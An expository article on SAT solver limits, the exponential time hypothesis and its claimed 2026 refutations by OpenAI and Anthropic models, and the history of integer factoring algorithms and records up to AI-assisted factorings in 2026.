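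Industrial formulas have a lot of structure. In a formula that describes a circuit, the input bits determine almost all the other variables, and most clauses involve only one gate and its neighbours. Two versions of a chip are also largely alike, so a solver can prove them equivalent piece by piece, reusing short learned clauses. A random 3-SAT formula with about 4.3 clauses per variable has no such structure, and proving one unsatisfiable can be infeasible with only a thousand variables. Researchers can't yet predict very well which formulas will be easy, and Fichte and colleagues note that there is no good theoretical explanation of how solvers perform in practice.

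CDCL also has a proven limit that holds whether or not P equals NP. Resolution is a rule of logic that combines two clauses that disagree about one variable, as the solver did with clauses 1 and 2. Every clause that a basic CDCL solver learns follows from earlier clauses by resolution. So when the solver finds a formula unsatisfiable, its learned clauses contain a resolution proof, and it can't finish in fewer steps than the shortest such proof requires.

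In 1985 Armin Haken proved that some simple formulas have only exponentially long resolution proofs. His formulas encode the claim that n pigeons can sit in n − 1 holes with no two in the same hole. A counting argument shows that this is impossible, but resolution has no short way to carry out that argument. For 11 pigeons and 10 holes, the formula has 110 variables, one for each pigeon-hole pair. Eleven clauses require each pigeon to have a hole, and 550 forbid two pigeons from sharing one.

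Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi later simplified the proof. It goes roughly like this:

1. Every resolution proof for a pigeonhole formula must contain a wide clause, one that mentions a large share of the variables (after a small rewriting of the clauses).
2. Putting one well-chosen pigeon in one hole makes at least a tenth of the wide clauses true, so they drop out of the proof. What remains is a proof for one pigeon and one hole fewer.
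3. If the proof had fewer than 2^(n/20) wide clauses, repeating this would remove them all while about two thirds of the pigeons were still left.
4. The remaining proof would still be about a fairly large pigeonhole problem, so by the first step it would have to contain a wide clause, which is a contradiction.

For 1,000 pigeons, this gives at least 2^50 clauses, or about 10^15. The true number is much larger, and basic CDCL solvers are already slow with around a dozen pigeons.

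The limit extends beyond pigeonhole formulas. In 1988 Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved that random 3-SAT formulas with enough clauses per variable almost always need resolution proofs of length exponential in the number of variables. A satisfiable formula can be hard for the same reason, because one bad early guess may leave the solver with an unsatisfiable remainder to refute.

### Getting around the limit

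A solver that reasons only by resolution needs at least as many steps as the shortest resolution proof, however good its guesses, code and restart rules are. Other kinds of reasoning can give shorter proofs. For example, a solver that treats "true" as 1 and "false" as 0 can add up the constraints. With eleven pigeons and ten holes, the total must be at least 11 but at most 10, which proves in a few steps that there is no solution. Solvers can also use symmetry breaking. Swapping two pigeons doesn't change the problem, so a solver can add constraints that leave only one of many equivalent arrangements to check. Satsuma, the tool in the name of the 2026 main-track winner, does this, and mallob-quick used it too.

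Formulas built from XOR constraints, which fix whether the number of true variables in a group is odd or even, are another example. Green and colleagues point out that CDCL can need exponentially long proofs for these formulas, while Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving linear equations, takes polynomial time. Gaussian elimination can't handle other kinds of clauses, so a general solver has to combine it with another method.

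The room for faster SAT solving therefore depends on which methods are allowed. Solvers based on resolution provably take exponential time in the worst case, however well they are engineered, but no comparable limit is known for algorithms in general. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, outside experts are reviewing OpenAI's claimed subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT. The claim doesn't conflict with the theorems about resolution, but if the algorithm is correct, those theorems imply that it can't be a form of basic CDCL.

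Extending the limit to other methods has proved difficult. Researchers have also proved exponential lower bounds for the adding-up method, using other formulas. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that pigeonhole formulas have short resolution proofs if the proofs may also introduce new variables as abbreviations. Nobody has found formulas that provably need proofs of more than polynomial length in this extended system. Proving that every possible proof system needs such long proofs for some formulas would show that P and NP are different.

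## The exponential time hypothesis and the 2026 claims that it is false

Since nobody can prove a strong limit on every possible SAT algorithm, theorists assume that SAT is hard and work out what else must then be hard. They prove these results, called conditional lower bounds, with reductions. If problem A reduces to problem B, a fast algorithm for B would also solve A quickly, so if A has no fast algorithm, neither does B.

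NP-completeness works this way but only separates polynomial time from anything slower. More exact hypotheses give more exact bounds, as long as the reduction doesn't lengthen the input too much. If the reduction turns an input of size n into one of size n², an algorithm for B that takes 2^√N steps on inputs of size N gives only a 2^n algorithm for A.

### ETH and SETH

Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It states that there is a constant c > 0 such that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time O(2^(cn)). A series of algorithms that take 1.1^n steps, 1.01^n steps, 1.001^n steps and so on would refute it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) distinguishes this version from uniform ETH, which only rules out a single algorithm that takes 2^(o(n)) steps. Such an algorithm would refute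 both versions.

The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) states that for every δ > 0 there is a k such that no algorithm solves k-SAT, in which clauses have at most k literals, in time O(2^((1−δ)n)), where n is the number of variables. In other words, trying all 2^n assignments cannot be improved to O(c^n) time for every k with the same constant c < 2.

SETH implies ETH. To see why, suppose ETH is false, so that 3-SAT has a 2^(cn) algorithm for every c > 0. Then for any fixed k and any ε > 0, you can solve k-SAT as follows:

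1. Split the formula into at most 2^(εn) formulas with at most Cn clauses each, so that the original is satisfiable exactly when at least one of them is. The sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane shows that this is possible, with a C that depends on k and ε but not on n.
2. Shorten the clauses. For example, "a or b or c or d" becomes "a or b or y" and "not y or c or d", where y is a new variable. A clause with k literals needs k − 3 new variables, so each formula now has at most (1 + (k − 3)C)n variables.
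3. Solve each formula with a 3-SAT algorithm whose c is small enough that this takes at most 2^(εn) steps.

The total is about 2^(2εn) steps. Since ε can be as small as you like, SETH is false too. Without sparsification, the formula could have on the order of n^k clauses, and shortening them would add far too many variables.

### The 3-SAT record before October 2026

A simple program can solve 3-SAT with n variables in fewer than 2^n steps. A clause with three literals rules out one of the eight combinations of values for its variables, so the program can try the other seven and continue with three fewer variables. This takes about 7^(n/3), or 1.913^n, steps.

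In 1999 Uwe Schöning published a simple random method that is much faster. It starts with a random assignment, picks any false clause, and flips one of its three variables at random. It repeats the picking and flipping 3n times, then starts again with a new random assignment. If a satisfying assignment exists, it makes at least one literal of the false clause true, so each flip has at least a one in three chance of moving towards it. A random walk with those odds corrects j wrong variables with probability about 1/2^j. Averaged over all starting assignments, the success probability is about (3/4)^n, so the method needs about (4/3)^n attempts.

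*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) gives the records before October as 2^(0.4092n) steps (about 1.328^n) for deterministic algorithms and 2^(0.3865n) (about 1.307^n) for randomized ones. For 100 variables, that is roughly two trillion and 430 billion steps, compared with 10^30 for trying every assignment. Counting the satisfying assignments took about 1.637^n steps.

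Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL present such techniques as key to understanding why people believe ETH and SETH. The base of the exponential running time kept falling, but by smaller and smaller amounts, with no sign that it would approach 1. For clauses of k literals, Schöning's method takes about (2(k − 1)/k)^n steps, which is 1.8^n for k = 10 and gets closer to 2^n as k grows. The running times of the other known methods also approach 2^n, as SETH predicts.

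### From SAT to edit distance

SETH also gives lower bounds for problems that have polynomial-time algorithms. The usual starting point is the two-list version of the orthogonal vectors problem. Given two lists of N vectors, each with d bits, the task is to decide whether some vector in the first list has no 1 in common with some vector in the second. Comparing all pairs takes about N²d steps.

The reduction from SAT to this problem splits the n variables into two halves. Each of the 2^(n/2) assignments to a half becomes a vector with one bit per clause, which is 0 if the assignment makes the clause true and 1 if it doesn't. For example, with the clauses "a or c", "not a or d" and "b or not c", setting a to true and b to false gives 011, and setting c to false and d to true gives 100. These vectors have no 1 in common, so each clause is made true by at least one of the two assignments, and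 together they satisfy the formula.

Here N = 2^(n/2), so N² = 2^n. An algorithm that solved orthogonal vectors in N^1.9 steps, times a polynomial in d, would solve SAT in about 2^(0.95n) steps, which would contradict SETH.

The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of single characters that turns one into the other. The textbook method takes about n² steps for strings of n characters. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk reduced orthogonal vectors to edit distance. The basic idea is to replace bits with short strings, for example like this:

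| Bit | In the first list | In the second list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 001 | 011 |
| 1 | 111 | 000 |

The strings for two 1s, 111 and 000, are three edits apart, and every other pair is one edit apart. With long separators to keep the bits lined up, two vectors are d edits apart if they have no 1 in common and at least d + 2 apart if they do. Backurs and Indyk used longer strings and joined each list into one string. Their padding limits how many edits a pair with a 1 in common can add, so the total distance falls below a known threshold exactly when some pair has no 1 in common. The joined strings have length N times a polynomial in d, so an n^1.9 algorithm for edit distance would also contradict SETH.

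### The 3SUM and all-pairs hypotheses

Two other popular hypotheses don't involve SAT. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether three of n whole numbers add up to zero. After sorting the list, a program can take each number in turn and search for the other two by moving inwards from both ends, which takes about n² steps. The 3SUM hypothesis states that no algorithm takes n^(2−δ) steps for any δ > 0. It implies lower bounds for many problems in geometry. For instance, if you turn each number x into the point (x, x³), three different points lie on a line exactly when their numbers add up to zero, so deciding whether any three of n points lie on a line is at least as hard as 3SUM.

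The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of n places. A standard method checks, for each place, whether going through it shortens any route, and takes about n³ steps. The corresponding hypothesis is that no algorithm takes n^(3−δ) steps when road lengths can be any whole numbers of moderate size. As far as anyone knows, neither hypothesis follows from ETH or SETH, so refuting ETH or SETH would not refute either of them.

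### The announcements of 26 October

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved ETH. Hours later Anthropic announced that its own model had done the same. GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both models reached their proofs on 16 October.

Both companies claim to have a deterministic algorithm that counts the satisfying assignments of a k-SAT formula, for any fixed k, in 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) steps. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so a correct proof of either claim would refute both ETH and SETH. When the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of n, the log log n factor disappears from the exponent.

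*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one form of OpenAI's algorithm with a small example. Five assignments satisfy both of the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃". You can count them by scoring each clause 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, multiplying the two scores for each assignment, and adding up the products over all assignments. If the clauses had no variables in common, you could count the satisfying assignments for each clause separately and multiply the counts, but both clauses contain x₂.

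The algorithm replaces x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + T·x₃, where T is a number it can vary. The total is now 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause no longer depends on x₂, so the problem splits into two parts with counts of 3 and 1, and the total is 3. The slope at that point is −2, and following the line back to T = 0 gives the true count of 5.

In general the total is a polynomial in T. The algorithm evaluates it at values of T where the formula splits into groups, then works out the value at T = 0 from the results. A hard formula never splits completely, so the groups still share a few summary values, such as how many of their variables are true, and the algorithm tries every combination of these. It also needs the polynomial's slope and higher derivatives at each point, which take a lot of computation because changing T slightly reconnects the groups. OpenAI's proof balances the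 computation needed for these steps so that each group contains a shrinking fraction of the variables. This version of the proof gives a slightly weaker exponent, n(log log n)²/√log n. An appendix proves the sharper bound by a different method.

Anthropic's algorithm, as Majdoddin describes it, divides the clauses into clusters and gives each cluster its own copies of its variables. It must then count the ways to satisfy all the clusters while giving every copy of a variable the same value. To do this, it arranges the clusters in a square grid and rewrites the tests for agreement between copies as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs. For each term, it can merge either each row or each column into a single cluster with little computation. This leaves about the square root of the original number of clusters, and the algorithm repeats the process on them.

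Each extra level of merging multiplies the exponent by about 1/√2 but requires at least squaring the number of clusters, K. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent shrinks in proportion to 1/√log K. Since K can be as large as a fixed power of the number of clauses, this gives the √log n in the bound.

### When the new algorithms would be faster

Because √log n grows so slowly, neither algorithm has any practical use. If the constant hidden in the O were 1, the new bound for general 3-SAT would beat the old deterministic record only above about 10^65 variables. The actual constants are much larger:

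| Algorithm | Formulas | Older method | Size needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One clause per variable | Best earlier counting algorithms | 2^33,858 clauses |
| Anthropic | 4.26 clauses per variable | Best earlier counting algorithms | 2^552,042 clauses |
| Anthropic | All 3-SAT | Deterministic record | About 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables |
| OpenAI | One clause per variable | Best earlier counting algorithms | About 2^(4.4 × 10^10) clauses |
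| OpenAI | Random, 4.26 clauses per variable | Trying every assignment | Over 2^(5.3 × 10^11) variables |

The last row comes from Dias and Lima and the others from Majdoddin. The smallest figure, 2^33,858, is about 10^10,192, so "beyond 10 to the 10,000" is accurate only for Anthropic's algorithm on formulas with very few clauses. For 3-SAT in general, the number of variables would have more than 600 billion digits. These calculations appear in recent preprints, and Majdoddin wrote his with Anthropic's Claude models. But he reports that two other researchers' calculations agree with his where they overlap.

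The sizes are so large partly because Anthropic's proof needs at least K^9 clauses, and K starts at 2^18 and more than squares at every level. Majdoddin improves the method enough to lower the smallest size to about 2^420 clauses. He also proves that no algorithm based on the same kind of grid can beat the old records for general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, if you count only the largest term in the running time. A useful algorithm would therefore need a different idea, which his limits don't rule out.

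### How far the claims have been checked

Both companies published Lean proofs. According to Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026), OpenAI's proof covers exact counting for formulas with a fixed clause length, the weaker exponent with (log log n)², and the claim that memory use is polynomial, but not the sharper bound. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* also reports that Lean confirmed only a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute ETH. Reviewers have to check that the formal definitions of 3-SAT, running time and the machine match the usual ones. Popular AI inspected the documentation but did not rebuild the proof.

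Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, an MIT theorist who had long doubted ETH, told AFP that they are helping to organize an independent review (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). According to Самойлова's *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026), OpenAI had already given its result to a group of complexity theorists that included the researchers who proposed ETH. GeekWeek reports that three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof more readable before publication, and that other academics criticized the company for choosing its own reviewers.

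The reviewers don't seem to have announced a verdict yet, and specialists describe the claims differently. In November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) stated that ETH is false, while Molter wrote that the algorithms refute it "if the reported bounds hold". The claims are probably correct, because two companies reached the same bound by different methods and both had their proofs checked in Lean. But until the review is finished, it is more accurate to call ETH probably refuted than false.

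### What happens to the conditional bounds

NDTV's summary of a WIRED report, NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*, mentions that Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, thought about 50 of his papers could become irrelevant or need another look. Anthropic estimated that more than 800 published papers relied on ETH. The reductions in those papers remain valid, but their conclusions fare differently if ETH is false:

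| Conditional bound | Old assumption | If ETH is false |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT and independent set take 2^(cn) steps for some c > 0 | ETH | False |
| k-SAT approaches 2^n steps as k grows | SETH | False |
| Planar Hamiltonian cycle takes 2^(c√n) steps for some c > 0 | ETH | Unsupported, but a slightly weaker bound has a replacement |
| k × k clique takes k^(ck) steps for some c > 0 | ETH | Unsupported, unless assumed directly |
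| Edit distance takes about n² steps | SETH | Supported by a hypothesis about longer clauses |
| Three points on a line takes about n² steps | 3SUM | Unaffected |

If the hypothesis is false, a lower bound based on it is also false when the problem reduces back to 3-SAT with at most a constant factor more variables. In the independent set problem, for example, you look for a given number of points in a network such that no two are connected. The formula needs one variable for each of the n points, plus on the order of n more for a circuit that counts the chosen points. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the claims, if correct, would give subexponential algorithms for a large class of such problems, including vertex cover.

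According to the same paper, no such reduction is known for several problems in which the chosen points must form a connected network. The natural formula records a path between the points by giving each one a pointer to another, and n pointers take about n log n variables. With that many variables, the new bound has an exponent larger than n, so the SAT algorithm doesn't help. Faster algorithms for these problems may still exist, and ETH would no longer be a reason to doubt that.

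For many other bounds, Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the satisfiability hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt published in 1990. They prove that SH is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in O(2^(n^(1−ε))) steps for any fixed ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because n/√log n exceeds n^0.99 once n is large enough.

Most reductions still work under SH. For example, a known reduction turns 3-SAT into the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once. It converts a formula with s variables and clauses into a planar network (one whose connections don't cross) with on the order of s² points. An algorithm that found such cycles in 2^(N^0.49) steps for N points would therefore solve 3-SAT in about 2^(s^0.98) steps, which contradicts SH. ETH ruled out every exponent that grows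 more slowly than √N, whereas SH rules out only those smaller than √N by a fixed power of N.

SH can't preserve lower bounds that depend on a logarithmic factor in the exponent. For example, the k × k clique problem is to pick one point from each row of a k-by-k grid so that every two chosen points are connected. Trying all choices takes about k^k, or 2^(k log k), steps. ETH implied that no algorithm could do substantially better, but SH would allow one that takes 2^k steps. The new SAT algorithms don't provide one, because the obvious ways to write the problem as a formula produce either too many variables or clauses whose length grows with k. Molter reports that Stefan Szeider has proposed assuming the old bound as a separate hypothesis.

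Molter uses the assumption FPT ≠ W[1], which long predates the October claims. It states that no algorithm finds k mutually connected points among n in F(k)·n^c steps, where F is any computable function and c doesn't depend on k. From this he recovers bounds in terms of treewidth, t, which measures how far a network is from being a tree. ETH implied that no algorithm finds independent sets in 2^(o(t)) steps times a polynomial in n. FPT ≠ W[1] also rules out such algorithms, provided the o(t) exponent shrinks relative to t at a computable rate. So there could be an algorithm for finding independent sets that is subexponential in n, but still none that is subexponential in t.

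The bound for edit distance is easier to preserve, because the reduction from SAT to orthogonal vectors works for clauses of any length. Brunner and colleagues note that it is still open whether SAT with n variables and m clauses of any length can be solved in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a polynomial in m, for some ε > 0. If it can't, edit distance still takes time roughly quadratic in the length of the strings. This assumption is less well supported than before, since its most natural special cases, with clauses of fixed length, would all be much easier than people expected.

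### P versus NP and encryption

The claims don't settle P versus NP. If P and NP were equal, ETH would be false, but ETH being false would not imply that they are equal. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would reduce the exponent from n to a multiple of log n. The claimed exponents are still larger than n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0. Even a 2^√n algorithm, which would be much faster, would not run in polynomial time.

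The new algorithms don't threaten encryption at present. An attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key can be written as a SAT formula, but the formula needs thousands of variables for the cipher's intermediate steps. At that size the new algorithms have no proven advantage over older SAT algorithms, and trying all 2^128 keys is infeasible. Impagliazzo told The Standard's readers that the result is not a security threat, though later extensions might require stronger encryption.

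Subexponential attacks don't necessarily make a cryptographic system unusable. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Subexponential factoring algorithms have existed for decades, and users have responded by choosing longer keys.

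## Integer factoring

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor N can read messages encrypted with that key. A computer can multiply two 1,024-bit primes in microseconds, but the best known algorithm for ordinary computers needs about 10^35 steps to recover them from their 2,048-bit product. Nobody has ruled out a program that factors N in time proportional to its number of bits.

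The gap is about as wide for SAT, but the best evidence that SAT is hard is its NP-completeness, and factoring is probably not NP-complete. The yes-or-no version of factoring asks whether N has a prime factor of at most k. The full list of N's prime factors proves either answer, since a computer can quickly multiply them together and check that each is prime. If a problem with short proofs for both answers were NP-complete, every problem in NP would have such proofs. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most theorists doubt. A polynomial-time factoring algorithm would break a lot of encryption, but it probably wouldn't imply that P equals NP.

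### Two squares with the same remainder

Trial division tests every possible divisor of N up to √N, which is up to about 10^308 candidates for a 2,048-bit number. The fastest methods look for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by N. N then divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). Unless N divides x − y or x + y, each of them shares a factor with N, which Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors can find.

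Take N = 1649, whose square root is about 40.6:

1. Square the next few whole numbers and subtract N. This gives 41² − N = 32, 42² − N = 115 and 43² − N = 200.
2. None of these is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
3. So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 = 1,763, which is 114 more than 1649, take x = 114 and y = 80.
4. The greatest common divisor of 1649 and 114 − 80 = 34 is 17. That of 1649 and 114 + 80 = 194 is 97. Indeed, 17 × 97 = 1649.

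The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981, does this systematically. It collects values of x² − N that have only small prime factors, such as 32 = 2⁵ and 200 = 2³ × 5². If a prime p divides one value, it also divides the value p places on, so the program can mark multiples of p at regular intervals instead of testing every value. It then looks for a set of values whose product contains every prime an even number of times. Bernstein, in *The factorization of RSA-1024*, points out that such a set must exist once there are more values than primes, and linear algebra finds it.

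The slow part is finding enough values with only small factors. For a 250-digit N, each value has about 125 digits or more, and few numbers that long have only small factors. The number field sieve, which grew out of an idea John Pollard circulated in 1988, replaces each long number with two much shorter ones.

To factor 1649, you could write it as 11³ + 2·11² + 6·11 + 10 and let α be a solution of x³ + 2x² + 6x + 10 = 0. Equations between whole-number combinations of 1, α and α² remain true, up to multiples of 1649, if you replace α with 11. The algorithm looks for pairs of whole numbers a and b such that a + 11b has only small prime factors and a + bα factors similarly in its own number system. Multiplying the numbers from suitable pairs gives a square in each system, and replacing α with 11 turns these into two squares with the same remainder when divided by 1649. This method is much faster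 for large N, though it isn't worth the effort for a number as small as 1649.

### What the smaller exponent bought

Researchers express these running times in L-notation:

L_N[a, c] = exp((c + o(1)) · (ln N)^a · (ln ln N)^(1 − a))

L_N[a, c] is a power of ln N when a = 0, which is polynomial in the number of digits, and a power of N when a = 1, which is exponential. The quadratic sieve takes about L_N[1/2, 1] steps and the number field sieve about L_N[1/3, 1.923]. Both estimates depend on unproven assumptions about how often numbers have only small factors, though experiments support them.

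| Length of N | Trial division | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 426 bits (129 digits) | 10^64 | 10^18 | 10^18 |
| 829 bits (250 digits) | 10^125 | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| 2,048 bits (617 digits) | 10^308 | 10^44 | 10^35 |

These figures ignore the o(1) term, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for predicting running times. Reducing the exponent from 1/2 to 1/3 gives no speedup at 129 digits, a speedup of a few hundred times at 250 digits, and one of nearly a billion times at 2,048 bits.

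### Factoring records

In 1977 *Scientific American* published a 129-digit challenge number along with an estimate by Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, that factoring it would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers finished the job in 1994. The main records since then are:

| Number | Date | Digits | Computing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-129 | April 1994 | 129 | 5,000 MIPS-years |
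| RSA-130 | April 1996 | 130 | 1,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-155 | August 1999 | 155 | 8,000 MIPS-years |
| RSA-200 | May 2005 | 200 | 75 core-years |
| RSA-768 | December 2009 | 232 | 2,000 core-years |
| RSA-240 | December 2019 | 240 | 1,000 core-years |
| RSA-250 | February 2020 | 250 | 2,700 core-years |
| RSA-260 | 3 September 2026 | 260 | 13 GPU-years |
| RSA-896 | 19 September 2026 | 270 | Idle GPUs |

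The numbers in some of the names are lengths in decimal digits, and those in the others are lengths in bits. A MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a machine that executes a million instructions per second. A core-year is the work done in a year by one processor core, and cores became faster over the period. RSA-129 was factored with the quadratic sieve and the others with the number field sieve.

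Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year over two decades. Since RSA-768 was factored, the record has grown by little more than two digits a year.

Neither of the 2026 records needed a new factoring algorithm. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* describes how Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition moved an existing open-source program onto GPUs, with AI coding agents helping to write and tune the code. He estimated the cost at about $414,000. Weis (2026) used Claude to factor the current record number and gives the factors in *RSA-896*. Ivezic (2026) writes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that classical computers still cannot factor RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit challenge number.

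*New RSA number factored* estimates that breaking a 2,048-bit key would take about 10^10 times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. At Lu's prices, that would cost about $4 quadrillion, more than 30 times the world's annual economic output.

### Hardware and algorithms

The first two records, RSA-129 and RSA-130, give a fairly good measure of algorithmic progress, because MIPS-years count instructions and so don't depend on the speed of the machine. RSA-130 was one digit longer than RSA-129 but took a fifth of the work, mostly because of the switch to the number field sieve.

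Only a rough estimate is possible for the whole period from RSA-129 to RSA-250. By the formula above, the quadratic sieve would need about 280 million times as many steps for RSA-250 as for RSA-129. If a 2020 core executes about 10 billion instructions a second, the RSA-250 computation used about 5,000 times as many instructions as the RSA-129 computation. Better algorithms therefore reduced the work by a factor of about 50,000, and faster processors and larger budgets accounted for the remaining factor of 5,000. Either factor could easily be several times too high or too low.

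Part of the algorithmic gain came after the number field sieve was standard. In *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm*, Boudot, Gaudry and colleagues (2020) factored RSA-240 with much less computation than previous records had suggested, which they credit to algorithmic variants and well-chosen parameters. The factorization took fewer core-years than that of the smaller RSA-768, though on faster cores.

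Better hardware can also make an old algorithm much faster. In 1991, a version of the quadratic sieve took a few days to factor RSA-100 on a parallel supercomputer. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a modern quadratic sieve program, factors it in 51 seconds on one data-centre GPU.

The contributions of faster chips and better code are hardest to separate for RSA-260. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* quotes Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, as expecting RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation. That would be about 8,000 core-years, so each of Lu's GPUs did the work of about 600 cores, a factor that reflects both the chips and the code. Lu says he cut the computation needed in practice for sieving, the most expensive stage, about tenfold compared with the previous public state of the art.

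### Discrete logarithms

The best evidence that factoring could be much easier than it looks comes from a related problem, the discrete logarithm problem. When the powers of 3 are divided by 17, they leave the remainders 3, 9, 10, 13 and so on. The problem is to recover the exponent from the remainder, so the answer for 13 is 4. Cryptographers use the same problem in other finite fields, which are finite number systems where you can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

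Computing discrete logarithms modulo a large prime is about as hard as factoring. The number field sieve solves both problems in about L[1/3, 1.923] steps. Boudot and colleagues solved a 795-bit case of each with the same hardware and software, and the discrete logarithm took roughly three times as much computing.

Faster algorithms are known for discrete logarithms in fields of small characteristic, whose elements are polynomials with coefficients from a small field, such as 0 and 1 with 1 + 1 = 0. Don Coppersmith found an algorithm with exponent 1/3 for the main case in 1984, and nobody improved the exponent for almost 30 years. Early in 2013 Antoine Joux reduced it to 1/4. A few months later, he and Razvan Barbulescu, Pierrick Gaudry and Emmanuel Thomé published an algorithm that takes quasi-polynomial time, n^(O(log n)) for a field whose elements take n bits to write.

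The new methods use the fact that in a field with q elements, the polynomial X^q − X, despite its high degree, is the product of the linear factors X − a for every a in the field. By substituting other expressions for X, an algorithm can generate many useful equations instead of searching for them at random. It then rewrites the target logarithm in terms of logarithms of polynomials of about half the degree, and repeats. This takes about log n rounds, each of which multiplies the number of terms by at most a fixed power of n, so the total is n^(O(log n)).

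The speed-up was also practical. The record for fields of characteristic 2 was 613 bits in 2005. Joux reached 6,168 bits in May 2013, and another team reached 30,750 bits in 2019, although these larger fields had a structure that suited the new methods. Cryptographers abandoned systems that relied on such fields.

So an exponent of 1/3 that has lasted for decades may not reflect a limit. But whole numbers have no known counterpart of the identity for X^q − X, and the researchers who made the 2013 breakthrough have not found a similar shortcut for factoring.

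### Shor's algorithm

In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that factors numbers in polynomial time. It works by finding two squares, one of which is 1, that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored.

The number 1649 can be factored using the powers of 2. Their remainders when divided by 1649 repeat every 48 steps, so 2^48 leaves the remainder 1. Halfway through the period, 2^24 leaves the remainder 290, so 1649 divides 290^2 − 1 = 289 × 291. The greatest common divisors of 1649 with 289 and 291 are its factors, 17 and 97. When factoring a number N this way, the method needs another base if the period is odd or the halfway remainder is N − 1. For an RSA key, a random base works at least half the time.

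The hard part is finding the period r, which can be almost as large as N. A quantum computer can put a register into a superposition of a huge range of exponents and compute the remainders for all of them in one run. Reading the result directly would give only one random remainder, so the computer first applies a quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except near multiples of the frequency 1/r. A measurement then gives a fraction close to j/r for some whole number j, and an ordinary computer can usually work out r from it.

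With schoolbook multiplication, Shor's algorithm takes on the order of n³ quantum gates to factor an n-bit number, or about 9 billion for 2,048 bits if the constant factor is 1. In 2023 Oded Regev found a version that uses only about n^1.5 gates per run, up to logarithmic factors, but it requires about √n runs and hasn't yet replaced Shor's algorithm in practical estimates.

Real qubits make errors, so a machine must combine many of them into each reliable one. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take eight hours with 20 million noisy qubits. In 2025 Gidney lowered the number of noisy qubits to less than a million, with a running time of less than a week, partly by using approximate arithmetic that needs fewer reliable qubits. Both estimates assume that about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. On 1 December 2026, the tracking site *Is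 RSA broken?* (2026) still cited the 2025 figure and listed 21 as the largest number that quantum hardware had factored with Shor's algorithm. *New RSA number factored* says that even the factoring of 21 involved cheating.

Shor's algorithm factors integers quickly on a quantum computer, so any proof that ordinary computers can't do the same must use some property of ordinary computation that quantum computation lacks. The algorithm doesn't prove that ordinary computers can factor quickly.

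### Classical claims from 2026

Two recent papers claim to prove better upper bounds for ordinary computers, although neither gives a faster method in practice. *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026), a note written with Isaac Rudich, concerns algorithms that make no random choices, for which the previous best bound was about N^(1/5). The new algorithm finds a factor by counting the divisors of N that begin with given bits, using the counting method behind the claimed refutations of ETH. For every k, it takes at most C_k·2^(n/k) steps on n-bit numbers, where C_k depends only on k and could be enormous.

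Claude Opus 5.5 produced the ideas and the proof. Lean verified the proof, which is about 35,000 lines long. Rousseau and Rudich checked the 13-line formal statement but did not read the proof.

For algorithms that can make random choices, the best proven bound since 1992 had been L_N[1/2, 1], by Hendrik Lenstra and Pomerance. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports a claimed proof of L_N[1/3, 105] by a Google system called Cogentic. Ignoring lower-order terms, the new bound is lower than the 1992 bound only for numbers with more than about 18 trillion digits. Google had not released the proof's Lean files when the article appeared on 25 November. If the proof is correct, the exponent 1/3 is achievable without unproven assumptions, but the constant 105 is much larger than the 1.923 that practitioners already expect from the number field sieve.

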